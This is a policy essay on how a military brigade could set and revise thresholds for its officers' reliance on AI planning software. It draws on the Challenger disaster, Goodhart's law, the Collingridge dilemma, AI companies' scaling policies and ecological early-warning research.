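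The army could act earlier by testing captains every year against a fixed standard. But the threshold would then rest on a guess about how a captain's score predicts their later performance as a colonel, which nobody could check for years. Since captains can learn to plan by hand fairly easily now, the army should set the threshold high and accept that some of the practice may prove unnecessary.

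### How Challenger changed what counted as normal

Few staffs would decide to stop checking their software, but a tired staff might skip the second check on one convoy, find that nothing goes wrong, and skip it for every convoy by the summer. A year later, it might skip the check on attacks. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that she made the idea widely known in a 1996 book on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven.

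Each of the shuttle's booster rockets consisted of segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints between them. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch these rings at all. Then the damage began:

| When | What engineers found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a ring by 0.053 inches | The top-level review for the next flight did not hear of it |
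| February 1984 | Two rings had eroded on one flight | Thiokol calculated a maximum possible erosion of 0.090 inches; flights continued because a ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, gas had passed the main rings in several joints | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| June 1985 | A ring from an April flight had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed | NASA imposed a formal launch constraint, which the project manager waived for every later flight |

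Engineers had written down the 0.090-inch limit beforehand, and the damage to the ring found in June 1985 exceeded it by 90 per cent. They blamed a leak test that had failed to reveal a bad seal, rather than concluding that they didn't understand the joint. They raised the test pressure and kept flying. When a member of the commission suggested that the criteria for flight had gone up as the damage did, Lawrence Mulloy, the project manager, agreed that this had happened with the failed seal. Five days before the last launch, NASA staff mistakenly marked the problem as closed.

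Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why competent people accepted this. Some warnings were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none. Others seemed too unusual to happen again, and some became so common that they looked like normal operation. NASA had a four-level review before every launch, but the reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for evidence, so they confirmed what the engineers already believed. Seventeen years later, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after a similar history of accepting damage from foam debris, and its programmes still funded the safety offices that oversaw them.

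The managers who discussed the cold on the night before the launch also left out the flights without ring damage. The flights with damage had occurred in both warm and cool weather. When the commission compared all the flights, it found damage on all four with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. A brigade that investigates only the errors its officers miss could overlook a pattern in the same way, so it should record the successful checks too.

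Accepting more deviation can sometimes be right. A staff that has checked 5,000 machine-written grid references without finding an error has good reason to check fewer. To tell whether it is learning or drifting, the brigade should write down, before it relaxes a level, which result would prove the change wrong. It could predict that officers will miss no more than three of the next 20 seeded errors. If they miss more, the brigade should restore the old level automatically, without a meeting where people can explain the result away. NASA had such a prediction but let the same managers decide what to do when it failed. The people who judge the brigade's result should have their own evidence and a budget that the brigade doesn't control.

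### Measures that become targets

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply, as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell, adds that heavy use of a number corrupts the activity as well as the number. If a brigade orders its officers to alter 10 per cent of AI-drafted paragraphs, some will make trivial changes, such as moving commas. The figure then no longer shows whether they are reading the drafts (Goodhart's law), and the trivial changes leave them less time to read (Campbell's law).

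The best-known military example is the body count. Holding territory meant little in the Vietnam War, so American leaders measured progress by the number of enemy dead. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) describes how units exaggerated enemy deaths and played down their own losses to please their superiors. Even an accurate count would not have measured the Viet Cong's determination to keep fighting. General Douglas Kinnard later found that only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the count an effective measure. Many of them may have doubted it during the war, but the counting continued.

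Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, draws on this history to warn staffs using AI not to rely too heavily on numbers. His warning applies equally to numbers meant to limit AI. A controller who works for the brigade commander could plant errors that are easy to find, or hold the exercise after a quiet weekend. Outside controllers who choose the date and change the type of error would make this harder.

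Officers have little reason to cheat on a test if failing only leads to more training, but a strong reason if it means losing the software or a promotion. An army therefore has to choose between a mild response, which keeps the results reliable, and a severe one, which gives the threshold more force. For a first alarm, reliable results matter more, so the army should choose a mild response and keep individual results out of promotion files.

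A threshold can also change people's idea of what is acceptable without anyone cheating. American commanders used to need a more senior officer's approval for a strike if planners expected it to kill more civilians than a set cut-off. The cut-off was meant to decide who approved a strike, but critics argue that it encouraged commanders to treat any death toll below it as tolerable. Likewise, if a staff can miss four errors in 20 before anyone acts, it could come to regard four misses as a pass.

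### Fear of a faster enemy

A limit does no harm until it stops somebody from doing something. Suppose a brigade defending a bridge has failed two tests and must now have a second officer recheck every important estimate, which takes two hours. Then a report arrives that the enemy will attack in eight hours. If the commander thinks the delay would lower the chance of holding the bridge by 15 percentage points and the recheck would raise it by only five, skipping the recheck is the right decision.

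Staffs may make that calculation often, because speed has become central to how armies expect to win. War on the Rocks describes militaries racing to put AI into their command systems, with acting faster than the opponent as the new theory of victory. Even Gallitelli, who warns about numbers, sees a critical need to act effectively first. But nobody knows exactly how fast the enemy plans, and every headquarters can imagine a faster enemy. The estimate of the enemy's speed may also come from the same software that the officers are supposed to be checking.

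The only pressure on NASA was a launch schedule, yet its contractor, Thiokol, still dropped its temperature limit. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Thiokol first advised in writing against launching below 53°F. Its managers then reversed that advice, although their engineers still objected. The joints were at about 31°F at launch.

Pfaff partly answers the argument from speed. He thinks the side that adapts faster has the advantage, and that this isn't always the side that decides faster. An army that quickly discovers its mistakes may do better than one that issues orders sooner. That is plausible over a campaign, but it doesn't help a brigade with eight hours left.

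For that case, the army could agree in peacetime on a second, looser threshold and say who may switch to it. A waiver could expire after 48 hours unless the division renews it and gives a reason. The commander in the example could then legitimately skip the recheck without the exception becoming normal practice for the next staff.

### The AI companies' thresholds

AI companies have tried to set thresholds in advance, but for what their models can do rather than for how people rely on them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 named dangerous capabilities, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind.

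It proved hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. This is a sensible response to an unclear result, and a brigade could do the same by adding checks whenever a test fails to show that its officers are still catching errors.

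In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one careful company stopped while others went ahead. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

An AI company that pauses could lose its place in the market, whereas a second officer's recheck takes a brigade two hours, so the brigade is more likely to follow through under pressure. The companies also wrote their own rules and could rewrite them, which a brigade can't do if its division controls the threshold. The division may be just as afraid of falling behind, though.

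### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge of Aston University described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, it is easy to change but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the early ignorance is hard to avoid because many effects appear only once people have put the technology into products, used it widely and built other things around it.

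The Pentagon could have changed the rules with little disruption in early 2025, when few of its people used generative AI, but it had almost no evidence about planning staffs. Most of its people have now used the software, so the Pentagon could collect plenty of evidence, but headquarters are already arranging their work around it.

The dilemma is milder for an army than for a whole society in one respect because, as Kahn points out, militaries have unusual control over their users through testing, doctrine and training. A general can order every headquarters to stop using a piece of software immediately. But an order can't restore skills that officers never learned, or refill planning posts that the army abolished because the software saved time.

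Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo easily. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, re-examine his work in light of current concerns about responsibility and accountability in innovation. Those concerns matter in a headquarters too, because even an easy correction won't happen if it is nobody's job to make it.

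### Whether a tipping point would give warning

An army would not need to know the right threshold in advance if its staffs gave off a recognisable signal shortly before they became dependent. Ecologists have looked for such signals in lakes and fisheries, which can change abruptly after years of slow pressure. The theory is that a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. A simple model is

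*x*ₜ₊₁ = *φx*ₜ + random noise

where *x*ₜ is the distance from the normal value at time *t*, and *φ* is the share of that distance that remains one step later. With *φ* at 0.5, half of a disturbance has gone after one step. With *φ* at 0.9, that takes between six and seven steps. Each measurement also becomes more like the one before, a property called autocorrelation. The measurements spread out too, because their variance is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − *φ*². As *φ* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples.

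In an experiment reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) gradually added predatory fish to a lake and saw warning signs more than a year before its food web had finished changing. They measured the lake often, had a similar lake for comparison, and had good reason to expect a sudden change.

Early warning indicators have a poor record in ordinary monitoring data. Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), in *Do Early Warning Indicators Consistently Predict Nonlinear Change in Long-Term Ecological Data?*, examined 126 series of measurements from seas and fresh water. They found 170 cases in which rising variance gave a warning, an abrupt change occurred, or both. The warning and the change went together in only 9 per cent of these cases, while 53 per cent were false alarms and 38 per cent were changes without a warning. So about one alarm in seven was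 right, and about four changes in five came without a warning. Autocorrelation, another indicator, did only slightly better.

A planning staff would be an even harder case. Two exercises a year produce 20 measurements in a decade, far too few to detect a change in variance. Reliance may also grow smoothly, with no tipping point. If the army updates the software, the figures may jump for reasons unrelated to the staff.

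Recovery time may still be worth measuring, even if the comparison between a staff and a lake doesn't hold. The brigade could switch off its AI tools without notice once a quarter and record how long the staff takes to return to its normal pace of work. If that time grows from four hours to nine over two years, the commander has reason to expect a longer disruption in the next outage.

### Starting with a level that can be wrong

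No method finds the right threshold in advance, so the brigade has to start with a provisional one and correct it. Fixed review dates make correction possible, but each review is also a chance to loosen the threshold a little, as NASA did. Comparisons with teams that plan without AI guard against this because they provide evidence that doesn't come from the staff under review. When harm takes years to appear, neither reviews nor comparisons will catch it soon enough, and the army has to rely on being able to return to planning without AI.

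How strict the first level should be depends on how soon a mistake would show and how hard it would be to undo:

| What the brigade hands to AI | When a mistake would show | What it takes to undo | First level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting orders | The same day | An hour of retyping | Loose |
| Calculating march times | The next exercise | A refresher course | Moderate |
| Proposing and ranking routes | After many exercises with unaided teams | Months of practice | Strict |
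| Routine planning that used to train captains | After several years | Retraining several intakes | Very strict |

A very strict level could require the captains to write every fourth routine order without AI and let them use it for the rest, so the brigade would still benefit from the good plans the software helps them make. Starting with every tenth order is riskier, because if that proves too few, the brigade will have captains who can't plan without the software. If it starts with every fourth and unaided teams later show that every tenth is enough, it will have lost some hours.

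The rules should also cover missed reviews, because headquarters are busy and people change posts. For formatting, the existing level of AI use can continue. For the last two rows of the table, any permission to use more AI should lapse on the review date unless somebody produces new evidence for it. This would give officers who want the software a reason to run the comparison.

Staying able to plan without the software costs money. The brigade has to keep some planning posts that the software seems to make unnecessary, keep its manual templates up to date, and avoid contracts that tie its data to one supplier. A finance officer will see these as waste in every year without an outage. The army can reduce the cost by keeping the spare planners at a few headquarters and lending them to the others, provided that those headquarters can manage until the planners arrive.

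None of this helps much if war begins before the first review, because the brigade would be fighting with an untested threshold and have little time to test it. Its commander could still assign the officers who plan best without AI to the most important estimates, but only if the brigade had recorded in earlier exercises who they were.
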